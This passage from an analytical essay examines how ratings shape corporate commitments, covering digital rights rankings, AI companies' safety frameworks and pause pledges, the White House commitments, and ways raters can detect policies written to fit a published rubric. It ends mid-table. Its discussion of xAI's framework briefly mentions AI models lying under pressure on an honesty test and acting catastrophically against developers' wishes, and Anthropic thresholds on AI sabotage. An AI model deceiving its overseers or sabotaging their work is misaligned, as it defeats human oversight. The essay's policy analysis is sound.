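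MacKinnon viewed earlier gains more favorably. In a 2021 article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese tech giants among most improved companies in digital rights index*, she argued that Chinese companies had taken "meaningful steps" to protect customers from threats unrelated to government surveillance. That is plausible, since a company can protect customers from thieves without antagonizing the government.

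### Promises to warn users about government requests

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, began a scorecard called *Who Has Your Back* in 2011. It awarded companies stars for their policies on government demands for users' data. A company could earn one of the stars by promising to tell users about a demand, unless the law forbade it, so that they had a chance to challenge it in court.

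Company policies changed a great deal over the next few years. Apple earned one star in each of the first three reports and all six in 2014. By 2015 companies had adopted the original criteria so widely that the Foundation combined several of them into a single item and added harder ones. The scorecard probably helped, because it gave companies a short list of things to do and showed which ones hadn't done them. But technology companies also had a much stronger reason to reassure their customers after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013.

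In 2018, US prosecutors demanded that Apple hand over records of accounts that included those of members of Congress. A court order barred Apple from telling the account holders, and the government had it extended three times. Apple handed over account records, and it notified the people affected in 2021, after the order had expired. Apple had kept its promise to notify users, but the exception for legal bans removed most of the promise's value, because by 2021 it was too late to challenge the demand.

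Microsoft did more than its published policy required. In 2016 it sued the US government over secrecy orders of this kind, and it dropped the case the next year after the Justice Department limited their use. A lawsuit is costly, so it is better evidence of commitment than a star. But the lawsuit doesn't show that the star influenced Microsoft, which also had a commercial reason to sue because it sells storage to businesses that want to know when the government reads their files.

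These cases are public because the companies acted. If a company hands over data without telling the user, the user and the rater may never find out, so nobody can calculate how often companies keep such promises by counting the public cases.

### Which gains told users something

New policy text informs users if they can do something with it that they couldn't do before. By that test, several of the improvements in these rankings were useful, whatever the company's motive, and some weren't.

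| What the company published | What a user could do with it | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on removed posts and suspended accounts (no companies in 2015, seven in 2020) | Compare companies and years | Whether the removals were correct |
| A policy on data breaches (three companies in 2017, half of 26 in 2020) | Find out whether and how the company will warn them | Whether it does so after a breach |
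| First privacy policies from the Gulf telephone companies Etisalat and Ooredoo | Read the company's own account of what it does with their data | Whether the account is accurate |
| A way for Alibaba's and Baidu's users to get a copy of their data | Ask for the copy and look at it | Whether the copy is complete |
| Baidu's statement that it assesses human rights risks | Very little | What it assessed and what it found |
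| Mail.Ru's commitment to free expression and privacy | Quote it to the company | Whether it would last, until it disappeared |

The useful rows are not all due to the rankings. Ranking Digital Rights says that new laws in Europe, California and China drove much of the improvement on privacy, but that some gains came without any legal requirement. The clearest candidates for such gains are the figures on content removal, which it had been asking for since its first ranking in 2015, when none of the companies published them. *Stepping up to the challenge* (Oribhabor, 2020) reports that in October 2019 the campaign group Access Now wrote to each of the 24 ranked companies to ask for one improvement, and that only 10 had replied publicly by the following March.

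Disclosures can also be withdrawn. Twitter ranked first among digital platforms in 2020, largely because it published so much about how it enforced its rules. Elon Musk then bought the company, took it private and renamed it X. The company suspended its transparency reports in 2022 and 2023 and stopped describing who oversees human rights. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* records a fall of 14.6 points, the largest in the ranking's history. The earlier reports were informative, but publishing them did not commit the next owner to continue. X issued a new report in September 2024, a month too late to count toward its score.

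Withdrawals can be smaller and easier to miss. Ranking Digital Rights' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited* notes that people now have to register to read Alibaba's explanation of how its targeted advertising works, which used to be easily accessible. The same scorecard reports that South Korea fined AliExpress, the company's international shopping site, for mishandling users' information. The fine is outside evidence of the company's practices, but it doesn't show whether they got better or worse as its score rose.

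The best evidence of the companies' conduct in these cases comes from tests of their products. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the encryption in Chinese keyboard apps and in Tencent's messaging service WeChat. Baidu fixed the most severe flaws in its keyboard app but left some others. Tencent fixed everything Citizen Lab reported in its Sogou keyboard but did not adopt the group's suggestions for WeChat.

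Now that Alibaba and Baidu offer users a copy of their data, a rater could run a simpler test by opening an account, using it for a month, requesting the copy and checking what is missing.

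## Whether AI companies' published commitments hold once they become costly

Mail.Ru's promise to protect free expression disappeared soon after Russian authorities pressured the company. Some promises in AI companies' safety frameworks would cost much more to keep, because a company would have to hold back a model just as it became valuable. If companies keep them anyway, a rubric that leads companies to make such promises does some good, even when the companies mainly wanted a better score.

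### Grok 4 without a model card

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed the Seoul commitments, and in February 2025 it published a draft safety framework (xAI, 2025). In July it released its newest model, Grok 4, without a model card, which is a report on what a model can do, where it fails and how dangerous it might be. xAI did not answer questions about whether a card existed, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

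Stelling and colleagues cite Grok 4's release as an example of a company not following through on its framework. But in the draft framework, xAI wrote only that it "may publish" information such as benchmark results to "relevant audiences" after a major release. The draft also applied only to models that were not yet in development in February, and Grok 4 may already have been in development by then. A lawyer could therefore argue that xAI had not violated its framework.

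The Seoul promise is harder to explain away. According to Nolan, it covered a model's capabilities, inappropriate uses and risk assessment results. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal trade secrets, but that exception hardly justifies withholding an entire report.

xAI published its first model card in August along with its final framework, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. That was about five weeks after Nolan's article. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reported tests for weapons, hacking and manipulation and cited its framework as the reason for them. Supporters of public promises can fairly say that critics had something to point to and that the company caught up. The criticism may not have been the cause, since by then xAI also had a California law to comply with.

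### What happened to xAI's thresholds

xAI's draft framework contained many more numbers than the versions that followed. The company released the final framework on 20 August 2025, three months later than planned (xAI, 2025), and rewrote it in June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

| Version | Numerical limits | Rule for safeguards or release | If a running system makes a catastrophe more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
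| February 2025 draft | 11 example figures, such as 30% on a hacking test | Safeguards are "adequate only if" scores stay within the thresholds | xAI "would" shut it down temporarily |
| August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; lies less than half the time on an honesty test | Safeguards "may depend on" benchmark results | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily |
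| June 2026 | None | xAI "will only proceed" if it finds the risks acceptable | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily |

Of the draft's 11 figures, xAI adopted only the limit on lying. It had written all 11 as placeholders, in the form "X% (e.g. 15%)", and said it would set the real ones later. Adopting the rest would have been difficult. On four of the six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, the draft listed an existing model that scored above the example limit. The best models of January 2025 scored 35.4% on the virology test, for example, against a suggested limit of 15%. xAI could have met that limit only by making a new model refuse the questions or fail them. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds, a month before xAI published a framework without them.

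xAI did not explain the change in the August text, although it said it planned to add more thresholds. It defended flexibility in general by arguing that better benchmarks may appear and that a model with risky hacking skills might still help defenders more than attackers. There is also a reasonable case for the new limit on restricted questions. A model that knows a lot of virology is useful to scientists, and the danger lies in what it will tell a stranger. But the questions belong to an internal test, so outsiders can't check the result.

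The honesty limit that survived was lenient, since a model could lie under pressure 49% of the time and still pass. The critic who called the framework dreadful also argued that the test has almost nothing to do with the risk of a model acting catastrophically against its developers' wishes. By June 2026 xAI had dropped the honesty limit too.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which the system "implicitly requires us to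 temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, and only for a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Suppose Anthropic has such a model and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of a catastrophe.

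| Who else has, or will soon have, such a model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Nobody, on clear evidence | To delay until it can make the argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors that can all make the argument | To delay until its own protections match theirs |
| Competitors, at least one of which can't make the argument | No delay |

People who fear an AI race worry most about the situation in the last row. Anthropic decides which row applies, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

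Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and no single company could provide some of the safeguards it might need at higher levels. It cited a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". It mainly argued that if only careful companies pause, careless ones will set the pace and the companies that paused will lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

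This argument has some force, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. The pledge was most useful for the case in which a pause would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it before that case came up, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it says it rejected that option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Because Anthropic removed the pledge instead, readers of the new text can at least see that it is gone.

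Some of the new promises are easier to check than the old one. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because other developers pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outside experts must review reports on highly capable models if Anthropic has removed important details from the public version, though none of its models had triggered this rule as of February. Anthropic also sets public goals for its safety work but calls them "not hard commitments". Most of these promises concern disclosure and would burden the company much less than a pause. A rater who counts documented procedures could therefore give the new policy a higher score even though it restricts the company less.

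Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what readers thought it had promised. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe it did. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it published its reasons along with a record of earlier changes. But under its own rule for changes, it only has to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so a promise can end on the day the public learns of the change.

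The right to amend is the widest escape clause in any framework, and all twelve frameworks that METR studied provide for updates. A fixed notice period, such as 90 days, would give employees, customers and critics time to object. By July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its framework, which still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### Weaker pause pledges at four companies

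Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines. Some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do. Meta's "we will stop development" was among the firmest clauses METR had quoted a year earlier.

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the institute's seven reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason for caution about the grades, which rest on judgment. It matters less for the finding about pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Anthropic itself describes its change.

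Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the institute, each would pause only if several companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and none promised to go first. The companies also did not specify what would start or end a pause.

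If every company makes its caution depend on what the others do, one company's retreat can justify another's. Stelling and colleagues warned of this when they found that several frameworks measured a company's risk relative to its competitors. A rubric can do little about this, because it scores each company separately and a conditional promise can be clear. A rater could, however, check whether the condition is likely ever to be met.

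### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic's best example of a kept promise is its introduction of stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025. Its policy required them for models that could help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic applied them even though it wasn't certain its models had this ability. It built software that screens users' questions and the model's answers, and says the policy prompted this work. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies have added similar screening.

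This is good evidence that a published rule can change practice, but it comes from the company itself. Anthropic describes the cost as "reasonable" and mentions no delayed release. It kept the promise at that cost, but changed the policy when it expected the next steps to cost much more.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Few companies give up a government contract to protect their ranking. But the dispute was about how a customer could use the model, not about the thresholds in the safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, so the limit Anthropic defended was narrower than the one it started with.

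Companies have also restricted releases, which costs them money. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks on them. The institute counts it among the systems that companies considered too dangerous to release without strong restrictions, and Anthropic did not release a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public until June 2026. But the February thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, not hacking. Anthropic seems to have held Mythos back for other reasons, such as the damage it could do and the blame that would follow.

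Kept commitments are also easier to miss than broken ones. A company that delays a model for a month to finish its safety tests may never disclose the delay, whereas journalists notice a missing model card within days.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

The cases above are a few high-profile decisions, but a study of an earlier set of promises covers more companies. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

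Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each worded as in the original text. They looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every item and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

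| Item | Companies that earned the point | How they earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 | Ordinary product announcements and documentation |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | All belonged to a US government consortium |
| Share information about risks through a forum | 7 | Mostly through an industry association |
| Test for every risk named in the commitment | 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic published such tests |
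| Share non-public information with the government | 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let a US agency test their models |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 | Anthropic described one |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 | |

Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped to sell the product or required only membership. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average on that commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, and the individual company scores fit the lower figure.

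A low security score may be sensible, because publishing a company's defenses in detail would help thieves. Eight companies also scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and the need for secrecy doesn't explain those scores. A reward attracts reports only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to advertise it.

Some points were easy to get. Fourteen companies earned full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they made no such models. Meta earned the child protection point by working with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them, so that they could apply the same standard to every company.

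Scores differed most clearly by membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Its six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The forum had published technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. Members may have used these reports to improve their practices or to learn what to document. Most members are also large or well-funded, with more staff to do both.

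Early signers also scored higher than later ones, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%. But six of the seven early signers belonged to the forum by the end of 2024, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the later group's average. Signing early therefore explains little by itself.

The study can't show that the commitments changed anyone's conduct, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Many would have announced their models' abilities anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did to meet it and, ideally, which of those steps they would not have taken otherwise. The researchers also recommend that each commitment specify what evidence would show it had been kept.

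### What changes when a company can be fined

The White House commitments carried no penalties, and nobody monitored whether companies kept them. California and the European Union have since made safety frameworks part of the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework meeting set criteria. According to GovAI, existing frameworks were also a foundation for New York's RAISE Act.

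A legal duty can make promises more informative, because readers have better reason to believe a company's "we will" when a regulator can fine it for failing than they did in 2023. The law can also set a minimum. xAI's December framework (2025) adopted California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, while the August version had focused on events with more than 100 deaths. Both versions also counted damage of more than $1 billion.

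But the same fine gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose a company has promised to publish its safety tests before every release, and finishing the tests would delay a new model by a week and cost $20 million in sales (an invented figure). If it expects an even chance of paying the $1 million maximum fine for one violation, the average fine is $500,000, too little to make it wait. Its lawyers can also avoid the fine by changing "will" to "may" at the next revision, with no penalty except perhaps a few points off its rating. Lawsuits, repeated violations and bad publicity would make breaking the promise riskier, but they would also make the softer wording more attractive.

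Rubrics reward firm wording, so a company can satisfy both its raters and its lawyers by using a firm verb and leaving the rest of the sentence vague. For example, xAI's June 2026 framework uses the phrase "will only proceed", which is the strongest wording on release in any of its versions and follows the terminology of the EU code cited in its footnotes. But xAI decides what counts as an acceptable risk, and it mentions "risk tiers" without defining them. Other changes are real improvements on paper, including a full risk assessment at least once a year and a security goal that accounts for state-sponsored thieves. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its failing grade for xAI does not reflect any of these changes.

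Anthropic responded to SB 53 by keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework and addressing the law in a separate compliance document, first published in December 2025. This lets the company discuss dangers that the law doesn't mention, but it may also mean that the more ambitious document is harder to enforce. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

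Companies can also use text that someone else has written. METR (2025) released a model framework based mainly on the EU code, with sample language and blank sections, and gave up its copyright so that anyone can use it. This can save a small developer months of work. But companies may copy the text whether or not it is true of them, as websites did with the O'Reilly blog's privacy code. The blank sections help because each company has to fill them with its own content.

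Regulators have had little time to show how they will interpret these texts. After Anthropic published version 3.0 in February 2026, Stelling and colleagues still described what counts as a violation under SB 53 as legally unclear, and in July the Future of Life Institute wrote that the American and European compliance deadlines were approaching. The most forceful government action the institute describes came in June, when the US Commerce Department relied on export controls, not a framework, to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

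A regulator enforcing Anthropic's remaining promises to delay would need to know what the company believed about its competitors. Under xAI's June text, the regulator would have to show that xAI had judged a risk unacceptable and gone ahead anyway.

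## Whether to publish the criteria, and how to detect writing for the score

Raters could keep some of their criteria private, which would make it harder to earn points with a phrase like xAI's "will only proceed". Many instead publish nearly everything, for good reasons.

### The case for publishing everything

Some raters make it easy for companies to learn from a published rubric. Stelling and colleagues, for example, quote the text behind each score next to their suggested improvement, so a manager could take the list to a meeting.

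Publication also lets outsiders check the rater. Wang and colleagues published the scores of individual companies in their White House study, so a reader can work out which of the study's two averages for model security is wrong. The World Benchmarking Alliance published its weights, so anyone can see that company practices had no weight in its 2026 results. A secret rubric would help a rater hide favoritism toward a client.

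Readers also need to know when the criteria change. Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets* describes what happened after MSCI moved in 2010 from indicators shared by all industries to indicators specific to each one. Some companies' ratings rose and others fell, though not because of anything the companies had done. In the following years, the number of individual shareholders in the upgraded companies rose by 16.9%. Large investors, who often have their own analysts, hardly reacted. Many small investors seem to have taken upgrades caused by the new method as good news about the companies.

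### The case for keeping some criteria back

The argument against publishing the criteria goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of the field if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. In 2004 Bevan and Hood applied the idea to English hospitals, which were gaming a published list of performance indicators. They wanted more randomness in the assessment, as in an unseen exam, where "it is safest for students to cover the syllabus".

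*U.S. News* had the same trouble with its published formula for ranking law schools. Some schools created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signaled that it would stop being "totally transparent about key methodology details".

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, collected these examples and worked out when this kind of secrecy helps the employer. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do both of two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, and only he knows which. If the employer announces a rate of pay for each task, the worker puts all his effort into whichever pays more for the effort it takes him.

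Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of fixed rates will get both kinds of worker to do both tasks. If the employer offers two pay plans, each with a higher rate for a different task, each worker would rather have the plan that pays more for the task he finds easy than the one that compensates him for the task he finds hard.

They propose drawing lots between the two plans and not telling the worker the result until he has finished. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of each task, because either could turn out to be the one that pays.

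Suppose a rater cares about working hours and fire safety, and a clothing company can put in 12 units of effort. (The numbers are invented.) Each point on hours takes one unit, and each point on fire safety takes 1.2. The rater doesn't know which topic this company finds easier.

| Scoring rule | All effort on hours | Effort on both, with equal results |
|---|---|---|
| Announced in advance: each topic counts for half | 6 points | 5.5 points |
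| Drawn by lot after the work is done: only one topic counts | 12 points or none | 5.5 points either way |

Under the announced rule, the company ignores fire safety because that earns half a point more. Under the lottery, ignoring fire safety still earns 6 points on average, but half the time the company gets nothing. A cautious company will give up half a point to avoid that risk, while a bolder one will still ignore fire safety.

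### What secrecy costs

The lottery works less well when the two topics differ more in difficulty. If each point on fire safety took three units of effort, equal work on both would earn only 3 points, and few companies would give up half their average score for certainty. In the model, secrecy also works better when the employer badly wants both tasks done, when the worker strongly dislikes risk, and when performance is easy to measure accurately. A published scheme works better if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, since he can pay more for the other one.

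Even when keeping the criteria secret is the better choice, it exposes the worker to more risk, and the employer has to pay him more to accept it. Raters don't pay the companies they score, so a company bears the risk without compensation. It usually can't refuse to be rated, but it can stop answering the rater's letters or say publicly that the ranking is random, which would be partly true.

The model also assumes that pay rises in proportion to each result. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough published scheme could beat the lottery, but they think workers would struggle to understand it. A simple version may be enough for a rater. If the rater announced that only a company's weaker topic would count, the clothing company would earn nothing for working on hours alone and 5.5 points for working on both. But one mistaken zero could reduce a good company's whole score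 to zero.

This model is hard to apply to corporate rubrics mainly because both of its tasks are real work. If the clothing company can earn the points for hours and fire safety by writing policies, a lottery will lead it to write two policies instead of one. Secrecy can stop a company from concentrating on a few topics, but if the rater scores only documents, the company will still mostly respond by writing them.

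### What European law requires ESG raters to disclose

*Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied to ESG raters since 2 July 2026, and existing raters have until early November to apply for authorization. It gives different audiences different amounts of detail.

| Who receives it | What the rater must disclose |
|---|---|
| The public | An overview of the method and data sources, the topics covered, the weights of the environmental, social and governance categories, the method's limitations and the main risks of conflicts of interest |
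| Subscribers and rated companies | All of that, plus the relevant indicators in each category, how the rater weights them, known shortcomings, and the reasons for any change of rating caused by a change of method |

Raters don't have to reveal trade secrets to either group. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises raters but may not interfere with the content of ratings or methods. ESMA's *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025) contains draft rules on the details, but under the regulation, those rules can't add to its list of disclosures.

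This arrangement is backwards if the aim is to stop companies from writing policies to fit the rubric. The companies that could do so can see the indicators, while a union or a journalist without a subscription sees only an outline. But the regulation is mainly meant for investors, who can see the detail if they subscribe, and it would be hard to deny a company an explanation of its own rating.

The regulation is stricter about feedback. Before a company's first rating, the rater must give it at least two full working days to point out factual errors. The preamble calls this "a pure fact-checking tool" and says rated companies should have no influence on the method or the outcome. Two days leaves little time to write a policy, but a rater can offer longer. It is unclear whether asking companies for more information, as Sustainalytics does, goes beyond fact-checking.

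Most human rights, privacy and AI safety rankings probably fall outside these rules. The regulation exempts nonprofits that publish ratings for noncommercial purposes, unless they charge companies for a rating or readers for access. It encourages exempt nonprofits to follow the transparency requirements but doesn't oblige them to. According to Esade, the regulation also excludes private ratings and those built into regulated financial products.

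### Ways to publish some of it

A rater could publish its principles and keep its scoring rules private. A clothing company would know that the rater wants factory workers to have reasonable hours, but not that a 60-hour limit earns the point and "strives to" doesn't. The company could fairly complain that it can't tell what to fix, and a rater could hide careless or biased scoring behind a broad principle. Vague legal standards have similar drawbacks, but courts often prefer them to precise rules. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that vagueness leaves less room for gaming in tax law and contracts. Courts also give reasons for their decisions, and a rater could publish its reasons along with the scores. Companies would gradually work out the rules from those reasons, as lawyers do from precedents, so the rater would have to keep basing its judgments on the principle rather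 than on a list of approved verbs.

Alternatively, a rater could publish 100 indicators and wait until companies have submitted their documents to announce which 30 it will score. Ederer and colleagues suggest something similar for jobs with many tasks, where rewarding a random few also saves the cost of measuring them all. Companies would know everything the rater cares about, and the rater could spend the savings on checking each scored item properly, perhaps with interviews.

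Scoring companies on 30 indicators drawn at random from the 100 would make their scores depend partly on luck. A company that meets 60 of the 100 would score 60 on average, but about a third of the time its score would be more than 7 or 8 points higher or lower. The rater could reduce the problem by scoring every company on the same 30 indicators, averaging several years, and publishing broad bands instead of ranks.

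Held-out indicators involve more secrecy, because companies don't know they exist. That seems unfair in a disclosure-based rating, where a company scores zero for failing to publish something nobody asked about. The rater can avoid this by excluding these items from the company's score and using them only to interpret gains on the rest. Raters already score items that don't yet count, as the Global Child Forum did when it tried out its indicator on consulting children. But this arrangement is a weaker deterrent, because a company loses no points for neglecting the held-out items. It has little reason to spread its effort unless the rater publishes the comparison under the company's name.

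A rater also shouldn't choose the items after reading the documents. In the model, an employer who sees the results before choosing the weights does at least as well as one who picks them at random, because the worker knows that a neglected task may be the one that counts. But a real rater could use that freedom to help a friend or punish a critic, or be suspected of doing so. It can avoid the suspicion by drawing the items at random and leaving a sealed list with someone else before it collects any documents.

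### Asking whether anyone used the policy

A rater can also publish every indicator and ask for evidence that is harder to write on demand. Instead of giving a point for a complaints procedure, it could ask for the record of one complaint, with the names removed, showing who handled it and what changed. Companies will object that these records are confidential, and those that cooperate will send their best case. The rater can reduce the second problem by choosing the case, such as the fourth complaint received in March, although the company could still edit the file.

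Few AI companies seem ready for this. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for involving internal auditors, so many of them may have no independent record of whether staff followed the safety framework. The scores are based on the companies' documents, though, and some companies may have auditors they don't mention. A rater that asked for an audit report would find out. The European Union's rules will make it easier to see which ESG raters look beyond public documents. When a company hasn't asked for a rating, the rater must say whether it had access to the company's managers and internal documents, and whether it visited the company's sites.

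Scoring conduct directly would leave organizations less room to raise their scores through the wording of their policies. For an AI company, a rater could record whether it published a model card on the day of release, and whether the card contained the tests the company had promised in its framework. But organizations game results too. Ederer and colleagues cite research finding that American hospitals responded to public report cards by avoiding sick patients. Similarly, a factory owner can improve a pollution score by selling a polluting plant, without reducing total pollution. Many of the worst AI risks also produce no results to score until it is too late to prevent the harm.

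Faking conduct usually takes more effort than rewriting a policy, and it tends to leave traces in other people's records. Raters can run some tests themselves, as Citizen Lab did with the encryption in Chinese keyboard apps. Where a rater can't observe conduct, it should say so beside the score, so readers don't treat a good grade for a promise as evidence of safe practice.

### Raters that also give advice

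Publishing less would also cause a problem by making inside knowledge of the criteria more valuable. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) produces ESG ratings and also sells companies advice. According to Cornaggia and Cornaggia, it has offered to help them "stay ahead of emerging shifts in environmental and social norms", on a web page titled "Improve ESG Ratings". Companies pay such an adviser mainly to save time when the rubric is public, but if it were secret, they might pay to learn what it contains.

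The European Union no longer lets an ESG rater sell consulting to companies or investors. A rater may offer some other services, such as investment services, from the same legal entity if it separates the staff and puts safeguards in place, but consulting has to come from a separate one. A sister company with the same owner can still sell it, and the two businesses would share an interest in satisfied clients. The preamble lists developing sustainability strategies as consulting but doesn't mention coaching a company on how to raise its score.

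People who rate AI companies could reasonably object to a strict separation between rating and advising. Few people understand both risk management and advanced AI, and if those who do must choose one role, companies will write worse frameworks. SaferAI both scored G42's framework and helped write it, and disclosed this. A rater in that position could have someone else score the companies it has advised. It could also give its advice in public, as Stelling and colleagues do with their suggested improvements. Every company then gets the same help for free, although companies also learn exactly what would earn the next point.

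### Comparing old and new versions of a policy

A rater can look for signs that companies are writing for the score, however much of its criteria it publishes. The simplest check is to compare a company's policies from before and after the rubric. The earlier version should predate the first consultation draft, because companies often read and comment on drafts. For each changed sentence, the rater asks whether it earned a point and whether it limits the company more than the old one did. A policy that gained ten points but no new obligations, dates or outside checks was probably rewritten for the score.

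Other things change in the meantime, especially the law. If a new due diligence law took effect in the same year, companies would have revised their policies anyway. Comparing the scored companies with similar ones that the rater didn't score can help. For the World Benchmarking Alliance's 2026 human rights benchmark, these could be companies just outside the top 20 of their industries, though the comparison is imperfect because the Alliance also assesses them, more briefly. If both groups made the same changes, the detailed rubric was probably not the reason.

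Researchers should also save the scores. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite work by Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, who showed that Refinitiv sometimes rewrote its past ratings, which made it look as though companies with better scores had done better on the stock market. The European Union now requires ESG raters to keep their working papers and correspondence for at least five years, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct each rating. Those files should show what companies sent in before their scores rose, but researchers can't demand them as ESMA can.

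### Looking for the rubric's own words

A rater can also search the new policy for phrases that appear in the rubric but not in the old policy. This would have worked well on privacy codes, where thousands of websites copied one line from the O'Reilly blog. Raters need to be more careful with corporate policies, because rubrics and companies borrow from the same sources. An AI company and its rater may both be quoting the EU's code of practice, and a clothing company and its rater the International Labour Organization.

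Suppose a company adds 50 sentences to its policy, and ten of them share a run of six or more words with the rubric. If seven of the ten also match an international standard that the rubric quotes, only three suggest that the company drew on the rubric itself, and one employee working from the rubric could have written all three. The rater would want to know how many such matches appear in the policies of companies it doesn't score.

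A match also doesn't show that anything is wrong. The World Benchmarking Alliance tells companies that "commits to respect" will pass, so it has little reason to object when they write it. And a company can write for the score without producing a match, since any competent drafter or chatbot can say the same thing in other words. The search is most useful for choosing which sentences to read closely for how binding they are.

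### A worked comparison with held-out items

Held-out indicators test something that a company can't hide by paraphrasing. Imagine a rater with 70 items, each worth one point. It draws 20 at random to hold out, announces the other 50 and scores a company on all 70. The company meets 20 of the announced items and 8 of the held-out ones, so it scores 40% on both. Two years later it meets 30 of the announced items and 9 of the held-out ones. (These numbers are invented too.)

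| | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced items | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Held-out items | 40% | 45% | 5 |

Improvement across the board should have raised both scores by about the same amount. Judging by the held-out items, general improvement seems to account for roughly 5 of the 20 points. The other 15 came from something that affected only the announced items, which could be wording written to fit the rubric or one of several innocent causes.

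The most important limitation of comparing scores on published and held-out items is that the company may have done what the rater hoped. It may have read the list, found that its factories had no fire drills, and started holding them. It would have done nothing about the held-out items because nobody had told it about them. The comparison can't distinguish this company from one that wrote a fire drill policy and never held a drill.

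The company may also have described good practices it already had but had never reported. Or it may have used the feedback stage to send documents the researchers had overlooked. It would have sent them only for the announced items, because the draft it saw included no others.

The held-out items may have been harder to improve. The random draw makes this less likely, but with 20 items it can still happen. The result could also be luck. The company initially missed 42 items and later met 11 of them. If those 11 had fallen at random among the 42, there would be about a one in ten chance that one or none of them was a held-out item, so this evidence is too weak to accuse a company of anything.

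| Remaining explanation | How the rater could check |
|---|---|
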